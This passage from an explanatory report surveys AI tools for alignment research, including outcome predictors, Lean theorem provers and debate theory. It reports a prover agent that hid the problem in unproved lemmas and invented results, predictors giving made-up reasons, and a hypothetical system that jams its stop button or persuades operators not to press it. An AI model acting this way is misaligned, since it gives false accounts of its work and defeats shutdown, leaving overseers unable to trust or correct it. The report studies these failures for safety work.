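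A system that searches only academic papers can also miss recent alignment research, because much of it first appears on forums. Jakkli and colleagues posted the main criticism of activation oracles online in March 2026, some months before a version titled *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* appeared at a workshop at a machine-learning conference.

### What the person asking still has to do

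In a study like the one on lying, these systems can take over the search for earlier work and much of the reading. An oracle can give a quick first answer about a model's activations before anyone collects labels for a probe. Descriptions of activations produced without a specific question can suggest explanations for behaviour nobody understands yet.

The researcher still chooses which model, text and layer to examine and what to ask, and small choices can change the result greatly. For one model with 27 billion parameters, Torrielli and colleagues found that the oracle named the secret word 6% of the time when given activations from the middle layer and 41% of the time when given activations from three quarters of the way up. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question changed their own oracles' scores by about 10 points. Researchers in an auditing game know the secret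 and can adjust these settings until the oracle finds it, but in a real audit they have to decide in advance which readings to take and run the controls on each one. An agent can make some of these choices, as in the last auditing game, but then the project depends on an agent again. Whoever asked the question must also work out what caused the behaviour, as the Anthropic researchers did when they suspected mistranslated training data, and judge what the evidence as a whole shows.

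## Models that predict experimental results and judge ideas

A research team usually has more ideas than it can test, so it has to guess which will work. The formula for choosing an informative experiment in the study of lying assumed that a predictor could give probabilities for results nobody had yet obtained. Researchers have begun to measure how well language models can predict such results. The simplest systems only answer a bounded question about two ideas, so they count as non-agentic.

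### Choosing the better of two ideas

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, gave a system a research goal, defined by a set of benchmarks (standard tests with numerical scores), and descriptions of two ideas for reaching it. The system had to predict which idea would score better on more of the benchmarks. For example, the ideas might be two methods of jailbreaking (getting a model to produce what its developers trained it to refuse), and the benchmarks would measure how often each method succeeds.

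The examples came from papers at leading AI conferences. A language model extracted the ideas and their results. The researchers paired only ideas from the same paper, since different papers often test under different conditions. They had 6,000 pairs for training and 1,585 for testing. Students checked the test pairs against the original papers. At least one idea in each test pair appeared after June 2024, the training data cutoff for the base model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

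Before it predicts, the system searches for earlier papers on the components of each idea, summarises them and discards the irrelevant ones. On 600 test pairs, the search raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 42% to 53% when the system summarised whole papers, but lowered it to 39% when it used only abstracts. Fine-tuning, or further training, on the outcomes of the 6,000 pairs helped much more, raising the accuracy of GPT-4.1 with the search from 51.9% to 77% on the full test set.

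Other leading models of the time, including OpenAI's o3, also scored around 50% without fine-tuning. Wen and colleagues describe this as no better than random guessing, but they asked about each pair twice, with the ideas in opposite orders, and counted it as correct only if both answers named the better idea. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) points out that guessing independently each time would score 25% under this rule. The untuned models may therefore have had some real ability, partly hidden by a tendency to favour either the first or the second idea shown.

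The researchers also recruited 25 experts in natural language processing, five for each of five topics, to predict the results of 45 pairs. The fine-tuned system was right on 64.4% of them and the experts' majority vote on 48.9%, a difference of seven pairs. The best experts on each topic, picked after the scores were known, together reached only 60%. The experts spent about nine minutes on each pair, so the result shows that quick intuition is poor, but people who think for a week before committing to a project might do better.

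Authors tend to publish a new method because it beat the older ones, so a system might score well just by recognising which idea is new. Wen and colleagues found that accuracy hardly depended on whether the newer or the older idea had won. They also found that the system had a slight preference for complex and specialised ideas.

A better test uses ideas that no one has published. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) had collected new ideas for prompting language models, some from experts and some from an AI system, for *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* Researchers later implemented 35 of these, spending an average of 103.4 hours on each. Wen and colleagues paired each idea with its baseline, the existing method it was meant to improve on, and dropped the ties. Their system picked the better method in 21 of the remaining 33 pairs, or 63.6%.

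The 63.6% is the most relevant figure for a working researcher, but the least certain. With 33 pairs, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 47% to 78%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing. The score is also hard to interpret without knowing how often the new ideas beat their baselines. If the baselines had won 21 times, a rule that always picked the baseline would also have scored 63.6%.

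### Smaller models and newer ones

Mule and colleagues showed that a much smaller model can learn a similar task. They built 11,488 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards for language tasks, which rank methods by their scores on a single benchmark. A fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters reached 77.1% accuracy, compared with 61.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5 without fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model was right on 71% of pairs with similar scores and about 85% of pairs with larger gaps. However, the training and test ideas came from the same years, so the test did not require the model to predict later research from earlier research.

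Performance fell sharply in other fields. On 705 pairs from areas such as speech synthesis and molecular property prediction, the same model scored 46% and the best variant 49%. Both scores are well above the 25% expected from guessing, but GPT-5 also scored 46%, so the small model, trained on language research, had almost no advantage over it in these fields. On the test pairs from the 2025 study, the best variant scored 67.5%.

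Some variants learned through reinforcement learning to write reasons before answering. The reward depended on the answer and its format, and in several cases the reasons got worse. One variant stopped giving reasons partway through training. Another justified its choices by calling an idea "more recent", although the descriptions contained no dates. A third kept writing coherent reasons, but a researcher could not assume that those reasons had produced the prediction.

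By October 2026, general models had become useful predictors without fine-tuning, at least for small experiments. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) gave five models a working program, its score and a proposed change to its code, and asked them to predict the new score. The 288 changes covered eight small machine-learning problems. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 predicted the direction of the change correctly 82% of the time, and its predictions had an $R^2$ of 0.49 (1 means predictions and outcomes lie exactly on a straight line, and 0 means they are unrelated). The figures for the weakest model, Kimi K3, were 69% and 0.13.

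Accuracy varied widely between problems. Opus 5.5's predictions had an $R^2$ of 0.94 for changes to a toxic-comment classifier, but only 0.39 for changes to a dog-breed classifier. In one dog-breed experiment, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra proposed a tenfold stronger penalty on large weights to make the score worse. Opus 5.5 predicted that the score would fall by 1.29 standard deviations, but it rose by 1.00. All five models also underestimated large changes in score, which would be a serious fault in a search for the rare idea that works much better than the rest.

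The test may overstate how well these models would screen a real list of ideas. Bansal and colleagues asked for half of the changes to be plausible but likely to lower the score, so they could study failures as well as successes. Such changes may be easier to recognise than bad ideas that their proposers expected to work.

### What a ranker saves

Suppose a team has two ideas, exactly one of which works, and tries them in turn until it finds that one. In random order this takes 1.5 trials on average. If a ranker puts the working idea first with probability $p$, the expected number is

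$$p\cdot 1+(1-p)\cdot 2=2-p.$$

At 63.6% accuracy, this is 1.364 trials, about 9% fewer. If each trial took 103.4 hours, the team would save about 14 hours. If the ranker's accuracy were at the bottom of the confidence interval, it would make the search slightly slower.

The saving grows with the length of the list. Let $n$ be the number of ideas, with still only one that works, and let $p$ be the chance that the ranker places it above any particular idea that fails. On average $(n-1)(1-p)$ failing ideas will then come before it, so the expected number of trials is

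$$1+(n-1)(1-p),$$

compared with $(n+1)/2$ in random order.

| Number of ideas | Trials in random order | Trials at 63.6% accuracy | Trials at 77% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.36 (9% fewer) | 1.23 (18% fewer) |
| 10 | 5.5 | 4.28 (22% fewer) | 3.07 (44% fewer) |
| 100 | 50.5 | 37.0 (27% fewer) | 23.8 (53% fewer) |

The saving can never exceed $2p-1$, which is about 27% at 63.6% accuracy. The table also assumes that accuracy stays the same as the list grows. Longer lists may contain more ideas of nearly equal quality, and the model trained by Mule and colleagues made more mistakes on such ideas.

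The same ranker saves more time when experiments take longer. With ten ideas and 63.6% accuracy, it saves about 1.2 trials, which is 18 minutes if a trial takes 15 minutes and about 127 hours if a trial takes 103.4 hours. If someone needs ten minutes to describe each idea in enough detail for the ranker, a team running the 15-minute trials loses over an hour by using it, while a team running the longer trials still saves about 125 hours.

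When some ideas take longer to test than others, a team deciding which to test first needs the probability that each will work, as well as a ranking. Suppose exactly one of two ideas works. One has a 60% chance of being that idea and takes 100 hours to test, while the other has a 40% chance and takes 10 hours. Testing the more likely idea first takes 104 hours on average, and testing the quicker one first takes 70. A predictor trained towards a Bayesian posterior, such as Scientist AI, is meant to provide these probabilities.

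Sometimes a team can test only one idea from a long list. Bansal and colleagues show that the top-ranked idea achieves, on average, a fraction $\sqrt{R^2}$ of the best idea's gain over the average idea, if predictions and outcomes follow normal distributions. For Opus 5.5 this fraction is 70%. The best of ten ideas lies about 1.54 standard deviations above the average, so the top-ranked one should lie about 1.08 above it. With 100 ideas, the top-ranked one should still lie only about 1.76 above the average.

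Two experiments measured the effect of a ranker inside an automated research system. *AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari and colleagues, 2026) used a scaffold that always builds on the best program found so far. At each step, a model wrote 15 possible changes and then, acting as the ranker, picked one to run. On 20 machine-learning tasks, the system took 14.9 hours to reach the average score that it reached in 24 hours without the ranker, a speed-up of 1.6 times. *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reported a sixfold speed-up from a similar arrangement, but on only five tasks with three runs each. Foster and colleagues' smaller figure deserves more weight because they ran each task ten times.

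Zheng and colleagues also found that their best model, which picked the better of two programs 61.5% of the time, picked the best of five only 31% of the time, against 20% for guessing. Even running the programs and comparing their scores on practice data identified the better one on the final test only 72.2% of the time.

Foster and colleagues also tried a ranker that could run small pilot experiments before it chose, which makes it an agent. In a separate test, three leading models picked the better program in 65% to 67% of pairs without experiments. Accuracy was 79% with five minutes of experiments and 84% with four hours. In the full trials, the average score was 0.684 with no ranker, 0.711 with a ranker that only read the programs, and 0.729 with one that ran five-minute pilots. Running every candidate and keeping the one with the best practice score would have given 0.748. The non-agentic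 ranker therefore captured about 40% of the available gain, and the agentic one about 70%.

### Forecasting what researchers will study

A system could also help a team choose a direction by forecasting where a field is going. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gave models the recent papers on a topic and asked for up to five ideas that researchers would pursue next. It repeated this for 52 machine-learning topics at 12 monthly dates, for a total of 624 episodes. Another language model then judged whether papers from roughly the next four months matched the ideas.

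The best method condensed the recent papers into a paragraph, then forecast from it. With GPT-4.1, at least one idea matched a later paper in 76% of episodes. With Qwen2.5-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, the figure was 95%, but the ideas were much vaguer. A judge that had not seen the later papers rated GPT-4.1's ideas 3.6 and Qwen's 6.5 on a scale of generality from 0 to 12. Across models, the broadest ideas matched later papers about twice as often as the narrowest. In an earlier version of the study, human annotators barely agreed on which papers counted as matches. The high hit rates are therefore weak evidence that these models can foresee specific research.

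Even an accurate forecast would describe what researchers will study, which may not be what most needs study. An alignment team looking for neglected problems might find such a forecast more useful as a list of ideas to avoid.

### Machine-generated ideas and automated judges

A ranker can only choose among the ideas it is given, and language models increasingly generate those ideas. In the largest study of such ideas, *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had 26 models propose hypotheses from the background of recent papers in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. The scientists who wrote those papers then rated the hypotheses for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and their own willingness to adopt them. In all, 6,749 scientists returned 25,139 sets of ratings.

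Models that answered without an extended reasoning stage proposed very similar ideas to one another, while reasoning models covered a wider range. Every model proposed null hypotheses, which claim that there is no effect or no difference, less often than human scientists did. This gap could matter in alignment research. In the study of lying, for example, the probe's output may have nothing to do with lying. If a model doesn't list that explanation, a ranker can't recommend an experiment to test it.

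Bao and colleagues then asked three models to rate the ideas on the scale the scientists had used. The models' ratings clustered in the upper middle of the scale, and their correlation with the scientists' ratings was no higher than 0.35 on any measure. A model with 14 billion parameters did better after training on the scientists' ratings. Given pairs of biology ideas, it picked the one a scientist considered more novel 69% of the time, and the one considered more probable 67% of the time. By comparison, in a separate collection of conference paper reviews, reviewers agreed with each other on 61% of pairs.

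These results may not hold for current models judging AI research. The three judges were models from 2025, and the study left out arXiv, the preprint server where most machine-learning papers appear. The evidence from AI research is mixed. Si, Yang and Hashimoto found that automated judges agreed with expert reviewers less than the reviewers agreed with each other. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) reports a more favourable result. A model matched the majority of five experts on eight of ten pairs of finished reports, while two experts agreed with each other only 58% of the time. But the test was small, and finished reports are probably easier to judge than untested ideas.

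Agreement with experts is also a doubtful goal. The scientists surveyed by Bao and colleagues preferred ideas that resembled their own, and the language experts in the 2025 study predicted results no better than chance. A judge that perfectly copied these experts would repeat their mistakes. Training on measured results avoids this problem, because the results can show that the experts were wrong.

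### Predicting results in alignment research

All these predictors of results were trained, or at least tested, on benchmark scores, and alignment research often has no agreed benchmark for the property being studied. Where one exists, as it does for jailbreaking, a ranker could be useful now. "Alignment" was one of the five topics in the 2025 comparison with experts, although it contributed at most 12 pairs. Automated researchers could also supply training data. In the August 2026 study of ten kinds of misbehaviour, Chen and colleagues' agents produced 1,601 methods, most of them with scores. If they were spread evenly, each kind would have about 160 methods and more than 12,000 possible pairs, though many would be near-duplicates.

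A model that predicts benchmark scores would still inherit the benchmark's faults. A ranker trained on the scores from the April 2026 study of weak supervision would have ranked highly a method that later brought no significant improvement to a production model. That ranking would have been correct according to the scores, so better prediction cannot fix the error, which lies in what the researchers measured.

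There are no results to train a predictor on for some of the most important questions, such as whether a training method removes hidden objectives from systems more capable than any yet built. A laboratory could train a predictor on the results of auditing games and apply it to real models, but it would not know how much accuracy was lost in the move. Mule and colleagues saw accuracy fall from 77% to 46% when they moved from language research to other fields, and they could measure the fall only because those fields had leaderboards.

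This becomes more serious if developers train other systems on the predictor's answers. Wen et al. and Mule et al. both suggest using their predictors to reward models that generate ideas. Such training would favour ideas that the predictor overrates as well as good ones. A team in ordinary machine learning would discover the overrated ideas when it ran them and saw the scores, but a team working in a part of alignment research without a trustworthy score might build on them instead.

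## Theorem provers and mathematical alignment research

Much of alignment research has no trustworthy score for a predictor to learn from. In mathematics, however, a small program can check every step of a proof if the theorem and proof are written in a formal language, so persuasive writing does not help a flawed proof pass. This makes a theorem prover the clearest candidate for a research tool that is narrow, powerful and easy to check.

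### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a proof assistant, a program that checks proofs written as computer code. It treats each mathematical statement as a type, the kind of label that programming languages use to separate numbers from text, and it treats a proof as an object of that type. Just as 7 is an object of the type "natural number", a proof that $b=a$ is an object of the type "$b=a$". To check a proof, Lean works out the object's type and compares it with the statement. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) gives a minimal example:

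```
theorem symmetry_example (a b : Nat) (h : a = b) : b = a := by
  exact h.symm
```

The first line introduces two natural numbers, an assumption `h` that $a=b$, and the goal $b=a$. The second line is a tactic, a command that reduces what remains to prove. This one reverses the equation in `h`, which gives the goal exactly. Lean then expands the tactics into a complete proof object and passes it to the kernel, the small part of the program that does the final check. If the second line used `h` instead of `h.symm`, the proof object would have the type $a=b$, and Lean would reject it.

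The kernel applies the same rules whoever wrote the proof, so a laboratory can use proofs from an AI system it does not trust. A few loopholes remain. Lean's `sorry` placeholder closes any goal without proving it, and an author can add false axioms, but a simple search finds both. An author could also change the theorem without saying so. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes AlphaProof Nexus, a Google DeepMind framework. To guard against such changes, the framework ends with a check that the agent has not tampered with the statement.

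Their analysis of failed attempts illustrates what the checking prevents. The agent often moved the whole difficulty of a problem into one unproved lemma that restated the theorem in slightly different words, and it kept doing so when told not to. In other attempts, it left lemmas unproved, claiming they were established results, which a referee might have believed in an ordinary paper, but the researchers found that it had invented them.

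### How a dedicated prover searches

AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's system for proving theorems in Lean, reached the silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Its neural network takes the remaining goals as input and outputs candidate tactics and an estimate of how promising the current proof state is. Lean runs a candidate tactic and returns the new goals, which become the network's next input.

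A search program decides which branch to extend. AlphaProof's search follows the pattern of AlphaZero, the successor to the Go program AlphaGo, which tries the move $a$ with the highest value of

$$V(a)+c\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n(a)}.$$

Here $V(a)$ is the average estimate from earlier attempts at $a$, $P(a)$ is the probability the network initially assigned to it, $n(a)$ is the number of times the search has tried it, $N$ is the total number of tries from this position, and $c$ is a constant. Suppose $c=1$ and the search has tried induction eight times and a split into cases once. Induction has $P=0.7$ and $V=0.3$, which gives a score of 0.53. The split has $P=0.3$ and $V=0.2$, which gives 0.65. The split scores higher because the search has tried it only once, so the search tries it next.

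Unlike a move in Go, a tactic can produce several new goals at once. Induction replaces one goal with two, and both must be proved, whereas only one of the tactics tried on a goal has to succeed. The search tracks both kinds of branching.

Each proof that Lean accepts becomes training data, so the network can improve without people grading its work. Because formal problems were scarce, AlphaProof's developers used a language model to translate many problems from ordinary language into Lean, a process called autoformalisation. A wrong translation does little harm in training, because it still gives the network a definite problem to practise on, but it matters much more when someone wants to know whether the original statement is true.

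Aristotle, from the company Harmonic, similarly combines a specially trained model with tree search, and adds a stage of informal reasoning. In January 2026 it solved Erdős problem 728, one of more than a thousand questions collected from the work of the mathematician Paul Erdős and his collaborators. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) calls it the first recognised Erdős problem that had no earlier solution in the literature and that an AI system solved autonomously. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes it as a minor problem that was solved with known methods.

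### Seven hundred manuscripts

The problems became much harder within the year. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model. The manuscripts form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Nearly all the results came from a single agent answering a single prompt, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, which cites Scientific American.

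A day later, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that a sign error had invalidated the argument in one and a construction that the other two borrowed from it. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* says about 42% of the main results have a Lean proof. Lean would have rejected the sign error, so results without one deserve more suspicion. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the manuscripts to be right or repairable but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve, which the company says number in the thousands.

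A Lean proof does not establish that a result matters. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field, of which seven seemed relevant to him and one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). An alignment team using a theorem prover could similarly end up with far more true theorems than anyone has time to read.

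Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that OpenAI claimed three more results on 26 October: a proof of the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension; a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely assumed limit on how fast algorithms can solve a certain problem; and a 1,147-page proof that Yang–Mills theory, part of the basis of modern physics, is mathematically sound. OpenAI has released the first two and is withholding the third while a committee of physicists examines it.

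### Whether dedicated provers keep pace

These results came from one of OpenAI's general frontier models. Direct comparisons also favour general models, as long as they can check their work and try again. *LEAP* (Kung, Song et al., 2026) puts Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in a scaffold that drafts an informal plan, turns it into a Lean outline, and splits the hard steps into lemmas until Lean accepts them all. When Gemini wrote each proof in one go, it solved none of the 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam, an undergraduate competition, even with 128 attempts at each. Goedel-Prover-V2, an open model specialised for Lean, also solved none. Aristotle solved nine, and Gemini in the scaffold solved all 12. On a new set of 60 olympiad-style problems, Gemini in the scaffold solved 70%, Aristotle 48% and Goedel-Prover-V2 5%.

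Tsoukalas and colleagues reached a similar result by starting with their most elaborate agent, which combined Gemini with AlphaProof and an evolutionary search over unfinished proofs. It solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem. They then gave those nine to a basic agent that had only Gemini and Lean, and it solved all of them, though it cost more on the hardest. The test shows that solving these nine problems didn't require AlphaProof. It doesn't show which agent would solve more of the full list, because they chose the nine from the elaborate agent's successes.

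Google researchers ran both comparisons with Google's own general model, but other papers report similar results. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes an agent system that turned seven theorems from two research papers into complete Lean proofs, while Aristotle failed on both papers after tens of hours. *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) reports that letting an agent revise its proof repeatedly matters more than any other feature, and is enough on its own to beat many complex systems. *LAMP* (2026) notes that specialised provers also do worse in unfamiliar areas of mathematics. This is a particular handicap in alignment theory, where the definitions are often new.

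Specialised components may still save money on hard problems, but they no longer clearly outperform broad models, which weakens the case for narrow systems. A team that wants the best proofs will now run a broad model in a loop. The result is an agent with wide knowledge, the combination that most worries people who fear scheming.

The team can still check proofs with the kernel, though, and can restrict what the agent does instead of what it knows. The team can supply a fixed statement, run the agent in an environment with nothing but Lean, and accept only a file that passes the check. A model with a hidden objective would then have little room to mislead anyone, but it would have much more if the team also asked for explanations, definitions or suggestions of what to prove.

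### Theorems about debate

Some alignment research already consists of theorems, such as Bengio and colleagues' bound on the chance of training a dangerous predictor. Other theorems concern debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems on questions too complex for people to judge directly. Two AI systems argue about an answer and keep narrowing the dispute until a person can judge the point that remains.

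In 2020, Beth Barnes described how a dishonest debater can build an argument so tangled that an equally capable opponent knows it contains a flaw but cannot efficiently find it. Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues overcame this difficulty for some problems in 2024 and for a wider class in 2025, but the 2025 guarantee held only on average over many questions. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), Li, Xun and colleagues proved a guarantee that holds for every question in the same class.

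In an example of their protocol, Alice defends a claim that is true if most of the 99 papers on a subject correctly support it, and Bob tries to show that she is wrong. Suppose Alice asserts that 66 papers support the claim. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of her 66 assertions are false. Bob has about a one in four chance of finding a false one by picking at random, and ten random picks would find at least one about 95% of the time.

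If Alice asserts that only 50 papers support the claim, one false assertion is enough to overturn it, and Bob might have to check all 50. The protocol therefore lets Bob object that the argument is too sensitive to small errors, and Alice loses if he is right. Li and colleagues measure sensitivity by a number $\rho$, chosen so that Bob can find a false sub-claim with probability at least $1/\rho$. In the example with two thirds of the papers, $\rho$ is 4.

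If each sub-claim splits again for $d$ rounds, one run of the debate catches a false claim with probability at least $\rho^{-d}$. With three rounds, 99 sub-claims each time and $\rho=4$, this is 1 in 64, so about 190 runs would catch a false claim 95% of the time. Checking everything would mean judging 970,299 claims. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it treats human judgement as a black box that only returns answers, so other theorists know which assumption they have to drop to make further progress.

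Well-documented cases of an AI system proving a theorem in alignment theory itself are hard to find. The closest is a result in optimisation from AlphaProof Nexus. It concerns problems of the form

$$\min_x\max_y f(x,y),$$

in which one player chooses $x$ to make $f$ small and the other chooses $y$ to make it large. Tsoukalas and colleagues chose a known algorithm and asked the agent to prove that its error shrinks in proportion to $1/t$ after $t$ steps, which is faster than anyone had proved before. They left the algorithm's learning schedule blank, and the agent found both a schedule and the proof. People therefore chose the question, and the agent chose one part of the final statement.

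Training two debaters against each other has the same general form. But the theorem requires $f$ to be convex in $x$ and concave in $y$, like a saddle with no extra bumps, and neural networks do not meet that condition. The result is evidence that AI systems could prove theorems of this kind for alignment researchers, but weaker evidence that they have already helped.

### What a perfect prover would be good for

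Even a perfect prover might contribute little, because nobody has a plan for making advanced AI safe that would succeed if someone could reliably prove a list of theorems fixed in advance. People who raise this objection add that alignment theorists seldom know exactly which theorem they want, because they spend most of their effort finding the right statement. One informal estimate, based on MIRI's mathematical work, was that a perfect prover could have advanced MIRI's field by a few weeks, compared with decades for some branches of mathematics. The prover could also suggest statements, but researchers would then have to worry about flaws in its proposed framework that the kernel would not catch.

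*A List of things I might do with a Proof Oracle*, written by someone who doubts that formal proof is a good roadmap for alignment, offers a modest reply. It lists 20 related problems for a prover of unlimited ability, starting with an encryption scheme that provably resists quantum computers. It also points out that a prover can answer requests of the form "find an $X$ with property $Y$", much as the optimisation agent found a learning schedule. The list offers useful ingredients, but it does not supply the complete plan whose absence prompted the objection.

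Proposals for AI with formal safety guarantees do try to supply one. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, argue for building systems that come with proofs that they meet stated requirements. A powerful AI system could write both the program and the proof, and people would have to trust only the checker and the requirements. In 2024 David Dalrymple and co-authors, including Bengio, Tegmark and Omohundro, set out a general framework with three parts. A world model $W$ describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are unacceptable, and a verifier supplies a proof that the system satisfies the specification within the model. A typical theorem would be

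$$P_W(\text{unacceptable effect}\mid\text{system in use})\le\varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a risk that people have agreed to accept.

This answers part of the objection, because the form of the theorem is now known in advance. Each new system needs its own proof, so a fast prover would remove a bottleneck. Dalrymple was already leading a programme on this approach at ARIA, a British government research agency, when the framework appeared. Provers have improved rapidly since 2024, which helps with the third part of the framework but does not provide a world model or a specification. Engineers can write both for a program that controls a pump, but the specification for a general assistant that talks to millions of people would have to define harm, a task that Bengio and colleagues consider close to solving alignment outright.

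### A valid proof of the wrong property

Suppose a laboratory wants a guarantee that its operators can switch a system off. It writes the requirement as "whenever someone presses the stop button, the system is off one second later", and a prover returns this:

```
theorem stops (pressed off : Nat → Prop)
    (h : ∀ t, ¬ pressed t) :
    ∀ t, pressed t → off (t + 1) :=
  fun t hp => absurd hp (h t)
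```

The last part of the statement, after the colon, is exactly the requirement, with `t` counting seconds. The proof is valid, but it relies on `h`, which states that the button never registers a press. This is true of this particular system because the system has jammed the button. A requirement about what happens after every press holds automatically if no presses register, so the theorem is true of a system that nobody can switch off.

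The laboratory could rewrite the requirement to cover every attempt to press the button. A system that persuades its operators never to try would satisfy the new version. Ruling that out requires a world model that includes persuasion and a definition of which kinds of persuasion are improper. The prover can handle each version once someone writes it down, but it cannot determine whether the current version is the one the operators need.

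Mismatches of this kind occur even in pure mathematics, where the concepts are much clearer. AlphaProof Nexus proved versions of two Erdős problems that used one of several senses of "density", and the curators then amended the problems to specify another. It also solved a version of a problem by the mathematician Ben Green for real-valued functions, and Green then explained that he had meant complex-valued ones. Green was available to settle what his problem meant, but nobody has the same authority over the meaning of "harm" or "honest".

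The theorems about debate fall short in how they represent people. Li and colleagues model human judgement as a function that returns an answer to any simple question, and their guarantee is relative to those answers. If people misjudge the simple questions, a debater who is honest in the theorem's sense will defend a false conclusion. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that the existing theory also leaves out how a model would learn the correct function. Even if honesty is provably the best strategy in a debate, training may not find it.

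The written explanation of a theorem can also differ from its formal proof. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to translate into Lean an argument that $x^3-x^2-x+1\ge 0$ for $x\ge -1$. The argument used the incorrect factorisation $(x-1)(x+1)^2$. Astra returned a valid Lean proof based on the correct one, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$, so the successful check gave no support to the original argument.

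They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's September 2026 solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. One estimate in the paper bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives of a function, but the corresponding Lean code uses five and so proves something weaker. Hansen still thinks the Lean code contains a real solution, according to Hindustan Times. A correct Lean proof may be enough for someone who only needs to know that the theorem is true. Alignment theorists usually need to understand the argument as well, because their theorems describe idealised systems and they have to work out which steps still hold in a real one.

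Tsoukalas and colleagues used a partial safeguard when they had a language model translate 492 open questions about integer sequences into Lean. Before attempting a question, the agent had to prove that the formal definition produced the first few known terms of the sequence. The laboratory with the stop button could similarly list plainly unsafe systems and require a proof that each one violates the specification. Any sensible list would include a system with a jammed button, and the failure to prove a violation would expose the mistake in the specification. The method works only for failures that someone has imagined, and a sufficiently capable system might find others.

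## Why conceptual work may resist being split into narrow tasks

The laboratory with the stop button could get a proof of any requirement it wrote down, but someone still had to notice that the requirement was wrong. If tools cannot do this kind of work, the case for them assumes that the tasks that are hard to split up do not decide whether the research succeeds. Sceptics think these tasks decide nearly everything, because a team with the wrong definition of honesty gains little from testing it faster.

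### Two ways to mark off conceptual research

adamShimi (2021), in *Alignment Research = Conceptual Alignment Research + Applied Alignment Research*, divided the field by what researchers do. Conceptual research clarifies confused ideas, such as deception or power-seeking, and looks for approaches to the problems this uncovers. Applied research tests those ideas by experiment and adapts existing fields, such as reinforcement learning, to alignment. He thought the field needed both, because success at conceptual research alone would tell people what to do without giving them the means to do it in time, while success at applied research alone would let them build and understand models without knowing what to be careful of.

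Carlsmith defines conceptual research by how people can check its results, regardless of the kind of thinking that produced them. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual breakthrough, but it doesn't fit this definition because physicists could check it through its predictions and its mathematics. Carlsmith describes three kinds of field. In "number go up" fields, success means improving a metric. In "normal science", researchers ask fuzzier questions, such as whether an interpretation fits the data, but experiments and formal methods limit the answers they can defend. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, people think and argue about a claim but never see the answer in time to use it.

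The two definitions usually classify work the same way. Both writers count the original proposal for AI safety via debate as conceptual, along with logical induction, a theory of how to assign probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. A proof assistant could check the theorems of logical induction, but no proof can establish that its criterion captures good reasoning. adamShimi classes an essay about how the human brain acquires its values as applied, because it adapts neuroscience to alignment, but on Carlsmith's definition the essay would be conceptual if nobody could test its conclusions for AI systems.

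Carlsmith's definition is more useful for judging tools, because developers need some way to tell a tool's good outputs from its bad ones. It also allows the boundary to move. As models became more capable, researchers began to run experiments on hypotheses about deceptive AI that had been purely theoretical.

### Turning "this model is honest" into a measurement

Suppose researchers want to know whether a model is honest. No instrument measures honesty, so they need an operationalisation, which is a mathematical definition or measurable quantity that stands for the informal concept.

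They might start with the share of the model's statements that are true, but this would count every innocent mistake as dishonest. A better measure compares what the model says with what it believes. Like the team in the study of lying, they could treat the model's answer to a neutral question as its belief, and define

$$\text{honesty score}=\frac{\text{replies under pressure that match the neutral answer}}{\text{questions with a stable neutral answer}}.$$

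They ask 1,000 neutral questions ten times each, and the model gives the same answer every time on 800 of them. They then repeat those 800 in situations that reward a lie. If 760 replies match the earlier answers, the score is 95%.

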